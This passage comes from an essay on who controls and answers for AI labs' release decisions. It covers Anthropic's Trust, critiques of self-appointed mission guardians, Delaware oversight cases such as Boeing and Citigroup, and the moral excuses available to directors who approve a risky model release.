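Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, confirmed to TIME in 2024 that even the directors whom the Trust elects have fiduciary obligations to stockholders. TIME concluded that these directors probably could not take a step as drastic as the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman. That may go too far, because a majority of Anthropic's board could dismiss Dario Amodei if it thought this struck the right balance between the mission and other interests, although it could not treat the investors' losses as irrelevant.

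The trustees could not properly ask, or even advise, their directors to put safety before everything else, because the Trust has the same three-way purpose as the company. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme events. The trustees might, for example, check that managers have an incentive to test models for catastrophic risks, or to protect the models from theft by foreign governments, instead of caring only about launching first.

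Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, so they do not need directors to pass them secrets. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would clearly be out of proportion to the benefit. This arrangement is better than the one most investors have, because the company knows what it has disclosed and to whom.

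Fried and Reiter read an earlier version of the charter as letting the trustees remove the directors they elect at any time, with or without cause, though the Trust's unpublished agreement might restrict this. The trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and since then the serving trustees have chosen their colleagues and successors. They first consult the company's directors and chief executive, whom they supervise and who have no vote in the choice.

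The choice of trustees affects what the directors hear from the Trust. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board* that the Trust added Stubbs in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees might be very good at noticing that executives had misled the board, but less good at judging whether a model was dangerous.

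Stockholders have two ways to restrain the trustees. Groups that have owned enough stock for long enough can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. A large enough supermajority can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, under what Anthropic calls a failsafe. Israel told TIME that Amazon's and Google's shares would not count towards the supermajority because those shares had no votes.

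Neither the size of the supermajority nor the exact procedure is public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong user loops, found nothing in the charter, as it stood shortly before the listing, that let stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that the failsafe must be in the Trust's own agreement. Mowshowitz read the registration statement to mean that, after the listing, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the people with the most power over the Trust include the executives whom its directors supervise.

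### Fried and Reiter's critique

Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can override investors. Critics usually fear that such guardians will do too little, gradually giving in because the company needs investors' money and its employees own stock.

Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot vote them out, and nobody can tie their pay to results, because there is no agreed measure of how much they have benefited humanity. They may therefore hurt both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

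They found only three companies where guardians could override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They left out companies like the chocolate maker Hershey. A charitable trust controls Hershey but uses the company's profits to support a school, so the trustees and the other investors mostly want the same thing.

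### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to preserve its social mission. It gave the subsidiary an eleven-member board and chose two of the directors. The other nine were independent and elected their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

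For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory that supported the local economy.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The independent directors objected to sales in the territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Zinger could not exclude those territories, because Israeli law forbids businesses to discriminate between customers by location. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever faced several lawsuits.

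In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in both Israel and the territories. The directors' effort to end the sales had led to a deal that made them permanent. The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a term limit that disqualified three of the independent directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

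The harm to Unilever is harder to measure than Fried and Reiter suggest. They note that its shares lost almost $10 billion within a short period, but Unilever had announced disappointing results at around the same time. The evidence that the directors' plan backfired is much stronger. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper discusses.

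It is less clear whether the directors were disloyal to the mission. Fried and Reiter say the directors went beyond it, because the company's historical concerns were things like sustainability and genetically modified ingredients, and its charter described the mission as nonpartisan. But the charter also mentioned eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", and a director could sincerely have thought this covered the sales. Vermont law required her only to act in the company's best interests. A duty of loyalty to a mission does not settle how a director should vote if people can read the mission in opposite ways.

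Mission appointees can also have outside ties. Mittal ran a nonprofit, the Oakland Institute, that received support from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, where she was a trustee. This does not show that she acted improperly, but colleagues should ask about such ties as carefully as they would about an investor's.

### Altman's dismissal as a question of loyalty

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accused the directors of breaching their duties. He told them that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

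The director had the better argument about loyalty. The board governed a charity that controlled the business outsiders had invested in. The directors owed loyalty to the charity's purpose, and the business had warned every investor that it would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". A hospital charity can likewise close a profitable clinic it considers unsafe, even if the clinic's lenders object.

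But a director who is willing to destroy a company for the sake of its mission needs good reason to think that this would help. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman. If they had gone, they would have built much the same models at a company that no charity controlled. Many of them owned valuable OpenAI stock, so they had a financial interest in the outcome, but the directors still had to take their threat into account. If the directors failed to foresee it, they made an error of judgment but were not disloyal.

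Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a second case of double trouble. The investors nearly lost everything, Altman returned, most of the directors left, and safety-minded leaders such as Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever later quit to start competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt that this would have happened if people with money at risk had chosen the directors.

Altman's dismissal fits Fried and Reiter's theory less well than the Ben & Jerry's case does. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and an independent review found a breakdown in trust, as Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). A director chosen by investors could also vote to dismiss a chief executive she no longer trusted. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that safety may not have been the real motive. It is also uncertain whether the dismissal made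 OpenAI less safe, because Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter demanding Altman's return and might have left eventually anyway.

### Replies to the critique

Fried and Reiter describe guardians as agents without principals, who act for others but answer to nobody. Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the Trust contains a reply. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves when they negotiate with a company, but the public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the harm it does. In the vote on delaying a release, outsiders stand to lose billions of dollars and have no say. They cannot elect a director, so someone has to choose one to consider their interests.

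Morley and colleagues, who designed the Trust, compare its trustees to the directors of a nonprofit hospital, who also choose their own successors. Hospitals show that such boards can work for a long time, but the comparison is imperfect because a nonprofit hospital has no stockholders to override.

The designers also tried to make the trustees accountable. Fellow trustees reconsider each trustee every year, the company and some stockholders can sue them, and the failsafe is a last resort. Morley and colleagues call the result a modest experiment. Another reply is the founders' belief that safety and commercial success depend on each other, since guardians who accept it are less likely to ruin the company for the sake of the mission.

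Three companies are too few to establish how often guardians fail, and at Ben & Jerry's the arrangement lasted two decades before it broke down. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians who harm investors have not necessarily failed, because the mission may require that harm. Their case therefore depends on the claim that guardians defeat their own purposes. In both of their examples, someone else could undo the guardians' decision, Unilever by transferring the rights to Zinger and Microsoft by hiring OpenAI's staff. Mission appointees therefore have reason to consider how others will respond to their votes, but the examples do not show that investors' appointees would protect the public better.

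Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of the failsafe, which they call a kill switch, but they accept that it makes the guardians more likely to do too little. They expect stockholders to leave the Trust alone if humanity is really in danger, and to use the failsafe only against directors who behave unreasonably.

People disagree about whether a danger is real. Suppose a director of the $60 billion lab thinks the chance of an accident is 2%, and that three months of tests would halve it. By her estimate, the delay would cost $1 billion and save the lab and outsiders $5.6 billion. The stockholders think the chance is only 0.2%. Halving that would save $0.56 billion, less than the delay would cost, so her vote for delay looks to them like a waste of money. They could remove her protection in good faith, believing she was unreasonable, and would be most likely to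 do so when she saw a danger they had missed.

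## Who is responsible when an appointed director backs a risky decision

Suppose an investor's director votes to release the $60 billion lab's model without the extra tests, the lab releases it, and the accident happens. Stockholders may sue her, victims may want the investor to pay, and the public may blame both whatever the courts decide. The business judgment rule protects her well in court, but not if she never tried to find out whether the model was safe.

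### The duty of oversight

Delaware directors have a duty of oversight, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems in their company. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no reason to suspect wrongdoing did not have to set up a system to look for it. Chancellor William Allen moved away from this in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for patient referrals. He thought directors could be liable if they had utterly failed to try to set up a reasonable reporting system.

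The Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they never set up any system for reporting risks, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty. The court classed this failure as disloyalty rather than carelessness, so a charter cannot release directors from paying damages for it.

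Stockholders rarely made much progress with such claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. A listeria outbreak in its products made many people ill, killed three and forced the company to recall everything it sold (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). According to JD Supra, Blue Bell's directors had no committee on food safety, no regular process for managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. The directors argued that government inspectors already visited the plants, but the court answered that nominal compliance with regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

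Two years later, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied *Marchand* to airplane safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. Boeing's board had five committees, none responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee, which handled risk, never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety between the start of the plane's development and its grounding in 2019.

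Boeing's managers knew more than the board did. An internal analysis had found that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software. Nothing suggested that this analysis reached the directors. After the first crash, attendance at the board's first call about it was optional. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the directors that the plane was safe and blamed the airline's crew and repair shops. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay their own investigation, and the second plane crashed weeks later.

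Zurn let the stockholders' oversight claim against the directors proceed, but she was ruling on untested allegations. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports, and their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing, because the claim was about the company's losses. Zurn acknowledged that the main victims were the dead and their families, who had to bring separate claims.

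A lab that sells powerful AI models would struggle to argue that their safety is a minor matter for its board. An investor's director should therefore find out which committee is responsible for safety, how often it receives reports, and whether those reports ever contain bad news. Zurn counted it against Boeing's board that managers had given it only good news.

### Why courts treat business risk differently

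Directors who monitor a risk and then take it are in a much better position. In *Citigroup* (2009), a Delaware case, stockholders complained that the bank's directors had missed the danger in its investments in subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. The board's risk committee had met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. House prices had been weakening since 2005 and several large lenders had gone bankrupt, but these warnings were public news about the market and did not suggest that anyone at the bank was breaking the law.

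Chandler gave several reasons for separating business risk from misconduct. Companies earn returns by taking risks, so directors who had to pay for every bad result would avoid risks that stockholders want them to take. People who know how a gamble ended also tend to exaggerate how foreseeable the result was. And a huge loss may be bad luck, since an event that directors correctly judged unlikely can still happen.

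Chandler left open the possibility that a claim about business risk could succeed on other facts. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) doubted that this meant much in practice, because Chandler had made such a claim even harder to win than an ordinary oversight claim.

The release of a dangerous model could resemble either *Boeing* or *Citigroup*. If the board never asked for safety reports, the case would look like *Boeing*. If the board received the staff's estimate of a 2% risk, discussed it and released the model anyway, the directors would cite *Citigroup*. They would have more difficulty if the staff had warned them about a specific flaw, because a court might see the warning as a red flag that they consciously ignored. No Delaware court seems to have decided which precedent applies to an AI release.

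Directors also act in bad faith if they knowingly break the law, even if it profits the company. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A board that knowingly released a model in breach of its own framework could therefore lose the protection that *Citigroup* gives to risky business decisions.

A board that knows nothing about a danger may be in more legal trouble than one that understands the danger and accepts it. This seems perverse, but a judge can find out whether directors received safety reports much more easily than she can decide whether a 2% risk was too high, and directors who read the reports may change their minds. Still, the duty of oversight does little to protect outsiders when informed directors decide that the risk is worth taking.

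A single appointed director is especially hard to sue. The claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. Stockholders can bring it instead only if they show that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially, for example because they face liability themselves. The *Citigroup* complaint made specific allegations against two directors, but Chandler did not need to assess those allegations because two directors were far short of a majority. If one of a lab's seven directors backed a release to benefit her fund and the other six acted in good faith, those six would decide whether the lab sued her.

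### When the appointor is liable

An investor is not liable for a director's mistakes merely because it appointed her. The main Commonwealth authority is the Privy Council's decision in *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1990). The bank was a shareholder in a New Zealand company that took deposits from the public, and it had appointed two of its own employees as directors of the company. The company failed, and the trustee for its depositors sued the directors and the bank for negligence.

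The Privy Council, the court in London that then heard New Zealand's final appeals, ruled for the bank. When the two employees acted as directors, they served the company and were not the bank's agents. The bank's instructions would not have excused them for neglecting their duties, and the bank was not liable for that neglect. The court left open the possibility of liability if an appointor acted fraudulently or in bad faith. A broader rule would have undermined limited liability, under which a shareholder normally risks only the money it has invested.

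The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, reprinted by FindLaw). A company called CPC owned Ott, a chemical manufacturer whose Michigan plant had polluted the soil and water. A federal law made anyone who operated a polluting plant liable for cleaning it up, and the government argued that CPC had operated this one. The trial judge agreed, mainly because CPC's executives sat on Ott's board and held senior jobs there.

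Justice David Souter, writing for a unanimous court, thought this was not enough. People who hold positions at two companies can "change hats", and courts generally presume that they are acting for whichever company's board they are sitting on at the time. The presumption weakens as their conduct departs from normal corporate behaviour, and is weakest when a director does something that plainly harms that company but benefits the other.

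G.R.D. Williams's conduct put CPC at greater risk of liability. He worked for CPC and held no position at Ott, so he could only have been acting for CPC when he issued directives on how Ott should respond to environmental regulators. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to examine his role. The Court also said that an investor may monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming liable for what happens at the plant.

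In the earlier vote at the larger lab, the supplier's employee favoured a release that would cost the lab $0.5 billion on average and leave her employer $1.9 billion better off. Such a vote could weaken the presumption, but only if the harm to the lab was plain. She could respond that she honestly doubted the safety staff's estimate. The supplier would take a greater legal risk if its own engineers, with no position at the lab, decided which tests the lab could skip. *Bestfoods* interpreted an environmental law in a case about a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary, so a court would apply it to an AI accident only by analogy.

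A victim might instead argue that the supplier is liable as the director's employer. Under a rule called vicarious liability, employers normally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd revisited* (Stevens, 2019) considered whether South African law might apply this rule to a holding company's nominee directors. *Vicarious Liability for Group Companies* (Morgan, 2015) described how English judges had extended it from ordinary jobs to relationships "akin to employment", largely in cases about abuse in religious institutions. The UK Supreme Court has since become more cautious about extending it.

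The argument for holding a supplier vicariously liable is that it chooses and pays the employee it sends to a lab's board, and may benefit from that employee. The main objection is that the supplier would have to pay for decisions it is legally forbidden to control, but employers already pay for some conduct they have forbidden. The argument for liability is fairly strong for a full-time employee and weak for a retired engineer with no other tie to the supplier. After *Kuwait Asia Bank*, few claimants would want to rely on it.

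### The same vote for different reasons

The courts' rulings do not settle who deserves blame. Suppose two of a lab's directors read the same safety report and vote for release. One, a professor with no ties to any investor, concludes that extra tests would find little and that waiting would do the lab more harm than good. The other, a partner in a fund that wants to sell its shares this year, votes that way because of the sale and does not care what the tests would find.

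In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished whether an act is permissible from whether the person who did it is to blame. Permissibility usually depends on the reasons for and against the act, not on which of them moved the person. If a third director asked whether she could vote for release, a sensible answer would address the tests, the costs and the people at risk, rather than her motives. So if the release was permissible for the professor, it was normally permissible for the partner too.

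On Scanlon's account, blame is a response to what someone's conduct shows about her attitude to others. The partner has shown that the lab's interests did not count for her when her fund wanted something else. She would have voted the same way even if the tests had been certain to remove the whole 2% risk, whereas the professor would have voted differently. Her colleagues therefore have reason to trust her less, even if the release goes well.

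Company law gives motives a larger role. The *Citigroup* opinion quotes an earlier ruling that a director acts in bad faith if she deliberately acts for a purpose other than the company's best interests. By that standard, the partner breached her duty and the professor did not, even though they voted the same way.

Scanlon allowed that in special cases a person's reasons can affect whether an act is permissible, and a director's vote is plausibly one of those cases. A judge who takes a bribe to acquit an innocent defendant reaches the right verdict but still does wrong, because people were relying on her to decide by the evidence. Stockholders rely on a director's judgment in the same way. The partner was free to support the release, but not to decide her vote by what her fund wanted.

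If the accident happens, both votes contributed to it equally. The professor has reason to regret her vote and to explain it to those who were harmed, but an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens. The partner can hardly blame bad luck, because she never considered the odds.

The professor was loyal, but she may still have been wrong to vote for release if she knew the tests would spare outsiders $5 billion in expected harm and ignored this. She would then be to blame for caring too little about strangers, and the partner would be to blame for both that and disloyalty.

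### "My role required it"

The law does not treat an investor's director as her fund's representative on the board, even if she says she acted as one. Mondaq reports that in *Central Bank of Ecuador v Conticorp*, the Privy Council said a nominee director cannot surrender his discretion to someone else, "however paltry the amount he may be paid".

She has a better excuse if she was loyal to the company. At the $60 billion lab, organised as an ordinary corporation, she could reason like this:

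1. A director must do what is best for the company's stockholders.
2. Releasing the model was best for them, because the delay would have cost the lab $0.4 billion more than it saved.
3. Someone who does what her role requires is not to blame for the harm that results.

If the safety staff's figures are right, the second premise is true. The first is less strict than it sounds, because a court would rarely have punished her for voting to delay, and she could also have resigned. At a public benefit corporation, the first premise is false because directors must also weigh other people's interests. In most cases, her role allowed but did not require her to vote for release.

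Arthur Applbaum questioned the third premise in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), using the example of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson executed criminals under the king, then executed the king for the revolutionaries, and later executed many of the revolutionaries. Applbaum argued that describing an act as part of a job does not make its other descriptions untrue. Sanson could have said that his job was to execute whomever the authorities condemned, but he was also killing people, so he still needed an answer to the usual reasons against killing. Similarly, a director who increases the lab's value by skipping tests is also exposing strangers to danger.

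The best argument for the third premise is that society divides moral responsibilities among different roles. A defence lawyer can argue for a guilty client because a prosecutor argues the other side and a judge decides. Similarly, directors could concentrate on the company while regulators and courts protect the public. This might work better than letting every director follow her own idea of the public good.

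This is a good defence when someone else is doing the other part of the work. A regulator can set rules for a familiar product such as ice cream and inspect the factory. It cannot protect people from a flaw in a new model if only the lab's staff and directors have seen the test results. A director in that position knows that if she does not consider the danger to the public, nobody else will, so she cannot leave the task to others.

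### "My vote changed nothing"

Suppose the board approves the release six to one. Each of the six can truthfully say that if she had voted no, the release would still have passed five to two. She may add that people are responsible only for results they could have changed.

If directors were responsible only when their own vote could have changed the outcome, none of the six who voted for the release would be responsible for it. But if the vote had been four to three, each of the four would be, because any of them could have stopped it. Directors could then escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by persuading one more colleague to support it, which is absurd.

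In a 1980 article about public officials, Dennis Thompson discussed "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision. He proposed judging each official by what she contributed, including what she knew and failed to say, rather than holding the person at the top solely responsible or spreading responsibility over the organisation until no individual had any. An official can then be responsible for a result even if it would have happened without her.

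Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for harm a group does when they intentionally take part, even if their own part made no difference. One example he used was the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm, but every crew deliberately joined the attack. A director who votes yes on a risky decision clearly takes part in it, because they intend the board to act on the vote.

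A director who voted yes for tactical reasons may have a better defense than one who says her vote changed nothing. Perhaps she wanted the tests but knew she would lose, and the majority offered to let her chair the safety committee if she supported the release. As chair, she might be able to delay a more dangerous model next year. This could justify her vote, but only if the vote did change something, so she would need evidence that the offer was real and that the next model was likely to matter more than this one.

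Directors can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. Suppose four of the six privately wanted the tests, but each assumed that the others had made up their minds. If those four had voted for the tests, the board would have chosen them by five to two, and three of the four votes would have been enough. No director could have changed the result by switching her own vote without saying anything, but any of the four could have done so by speaking up beforehand and finding that others agreed.

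The excuse therefore does not apply to the discussion before the vote. It is particularly weak for a director whose fund may lead the next financing round, because the other directors may give her opinion more weight than her one vote in seven.

### "I recused myself"

Suppose the cloud supplier's employee is a security engineer and the only director who can interpret the test results. She reads them before the meeting and suspects the tests missed a serious flaw. Because her employer would profit from the release, she tells the board about her conflict, leaves the room and says nothing about the flaw. The chief executive gives the other six directors a reassuring summary, and they approve the release.

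Her defence is stronger than it may look. By leaving, she did what many company lawyers would have advised. Rules on conflicts of interest work only if directors follow them even when they feel sure of their own judgment. If directors could stay whenever they had something important to say, they would always find a reason to stay. She might also be mistaken about the flaw.

The director's recusal means that she is not responsible for how the others voted, but she is still responsible for withholding a warning that they needed and could not have worked out for themselves. The warning ran against her employer's interests, so her conflict was no reason to distrust it. She could have disclosed the conflict, given the board her analysis in writing, answered its questions and left before the debate.

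Delaware law would not have stopped her, because her colleagues knew about the conflict. The *Citigroup* opinion adds that expert directors do not face a higher standard of liability than other directors, but that a director's knowledge is relevant to whether she acted in good faith.

The excuse would be valid if she had thought the model was safe and wanted to tell the others so. She would then have been right to say nothing, because the $2 billion at stake for her employer could have biased her opinion, and the board could have asked an outside expert instead.

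The six who stayed bear much of the responsibility in either version. They knew that their only technical expert worked for a company that would profit from most releases, and they could have recruited a second one or hired an adviser. Boeing's directors also accepted a chief executive's assurances without asking for more information, and Zurn treated this as part of the alleged failure of oversight. The engineer shares the blame for the lack of expertise if she took the seat without telling the board how often she would have to leave.

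### "I objected in private"

In another version of the vote, an investor's director phones the chief executive the evening before and tells him the tests were too short. He disagrees. She says nothing at the meeting and votes for release.

The director can reasonably say that a private talk is often the best way to change a chief executive's mind. He can back down without embarrassment, and a director who turns every doubt into a formal dispute soon loses influence. If he had agreed to more tests, few people would think she should have done anything else.

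Once he refused, though, she could have tried other methods. The directors who could overrule him did not know about her doubts, because she had told only him, and he wanted to launch the model and had already decided it was ready. She then voted for something she believed was dangerous, so the call shows that she understood the risk but not that she opposed taking it.

A private objection may not help her in court either. In the Boeing case, as Weil Gotshal (2021) points out, Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist". At that early stage of the case, an objection made in an unrecorded phone call would not count in her favor.

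A recorded objection could leave a director worse off if she then votes for the release. After the second 737 MAX crash, the Boeing director Arthur Collins emailed a colleague, David Calhoun, to propose spending an entire board meeting on quality. He noted that every board meeting at another company where they had both served began with product safety. Vice Chancellor Zurn cited the emails as evidence that the directors had known what their board should have been doing. If a lab director wrote in an email that the tests were too short and then voted for release, the email would similarly show that she knew about the danger.

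Under section 174 of Delaware's corporation law, directors can be personally liable for unlawful dividends, but a director who dissented can escape liability by having her dissent entered in the minutes. No such rule covers the release of an AI model. An objection in the minutes would still be useful, because her colleagues would have to hear it before they voted and anyone who investigated later could see that she had disagreed with the majority.

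### How responsibility reaches the investor

An investor can be responsible for what it did to bring about its director's vote, even if it is not liable for the vote itself. It might have told her how to vote, chosen her because she would obey, or rewarded her for the result it wanted, or it might have done nothing except profit from the vote.

| What the investor did | What would show it |
|---|---|
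| Instructed the director | Messages before the vote, or a sudden change of position that she cannot explain |
| Selected her for compliance | Notes from the selection, or a record of replacing directors who voted against the investor's wishes |
| Rewarded her | Terms of employment, shares of profit, and decisions about promotion or reappointment |
| Merely benefited | Accounts that show a gain, with no sign of influence |

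An investor that gives instructions is the easiest to blame and may also be liable. In *Conticorp*, the Privy Council found that the fund IAMF had acted only on the instructions of the people behind it. CMS's *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders* explains that IAMF's director, Mr Taylor, would have known that these people did not want him to question them. Comsure warns that appointors who expect a nominee simply to obey risk personal liability for procuring and assisting her breach of duty. A message that a fund "would prefer" an early release is harder to judge, because it might be honest advice or an order from people who decide whether the director keeps her job.

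An investor that appoints a director because she will follow its wishes may never need to instruct her. It has decided how she will vote before seeing any test results, so it shares responsibility for the votes it could have predicted. A director chosen because she sincerely favours fast growth is different, because she may still change her mind when she sees the results. A record of voting as the fund wished is weak evidence of compliance if the fund and the company usually wanted the same thing. Better evidence comes from votes where their interests diverged and from what happened to directors who went against the fund.

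An appointed director's financial rewards are relatively easy to document. Venture funds commonly pay their partners a fifth of the profits. If a fund would make an extra $200 million by selling its stake this year, its partners would share $40 million, and a director entitled to a tenth of that would receive $4 million. The fund might have set these terms years before the risky decision came up. The terms do not prove that money decided the director's vote, but the fund created the financial pressure and could have foreseen its effect. It could reduce that pressure by appointing someone from outside the firm.

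An investor that merely benefits from the decision is not to blame for it. Thousands of small stockholders and pension savers might gain from the same release, and it would be odd to accuse them all of recklessness. This changes if the investor knew about the flaw and chose not to use its contractual veto.

Even a blameless investor might owe victims some help, because it can profit from the lab while limited liability protects it from most of the cost of an accident. Suppose an accident at a $60 billion lab costs outsiders $500 billion. Even if they took everything the lab was worth, $440 billion of their losses would remain unpaid. A supplier with a 15% stake would lose at most $9 billion and could keep its profits from selling computing power to the lab. Morgan describes how some companies deliberately put dangerous work into subsidiaries with few assets so that victims bear the loss.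 A lab's investors may have had no such plan, but victims would be in much the same position.

### What outsiders can find out

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have disclosed how individual directors voted on any model release or pause in 2026. Often it is unclear whether the board, a committee or executives made the decision. Kolter's testimony established that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a delay, but not how each member voted.

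Outsiders can sometimes infer a little about a vote from the number of seats. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. If all seven voted on a release and a majority approved it, at least one of the Trust's directors must have supported it, because Razavi and the two Amodeis have only three votes. But outsiders still wouldn't know whether Razavi voted yes, let alone why.

Without such information, outsiders can hold a lab responsible for a release but have little basis for blaming or excusing any one director. All four excuses depend on what happened around the meeting, such as how close the vote was, who spoke and who left. People tend instead to judge directors by who appointed them. They may suspect the fund's partner and trust the mission appointee, although in a vote of six to one the partner could have been the one who wanted more tests.

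Stockholders can learn more, because Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them demand company records for a proper purpose. After the Boeing ruling, Weil Gotshal advised boards to document their work on safety with such demands in mind. But since 2025 the section has generally limited stockholders to formal records, such as minutes and papers given to the board, and minutes often record only that a motion passed. Messages between a fund and its director would be the best evidence of an instruction, but they usually come out only in a lawsuit, and Zilis's text to Musk became public eight years after she sent it.

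Labs have a reasonable case for keeping votes private, since a director may speak more freely in private and could lose the support of the fund that appointed her if a vote for delay were published. But the fund can often find out how she voted anyway, from her or from its other contacts at the lab, so secrecy mainly keeps the public from knowing. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and the members still disagree openly. But they do not depend on an investor for their seats, so their experience is only a rough guide to what a lab's directors would do.
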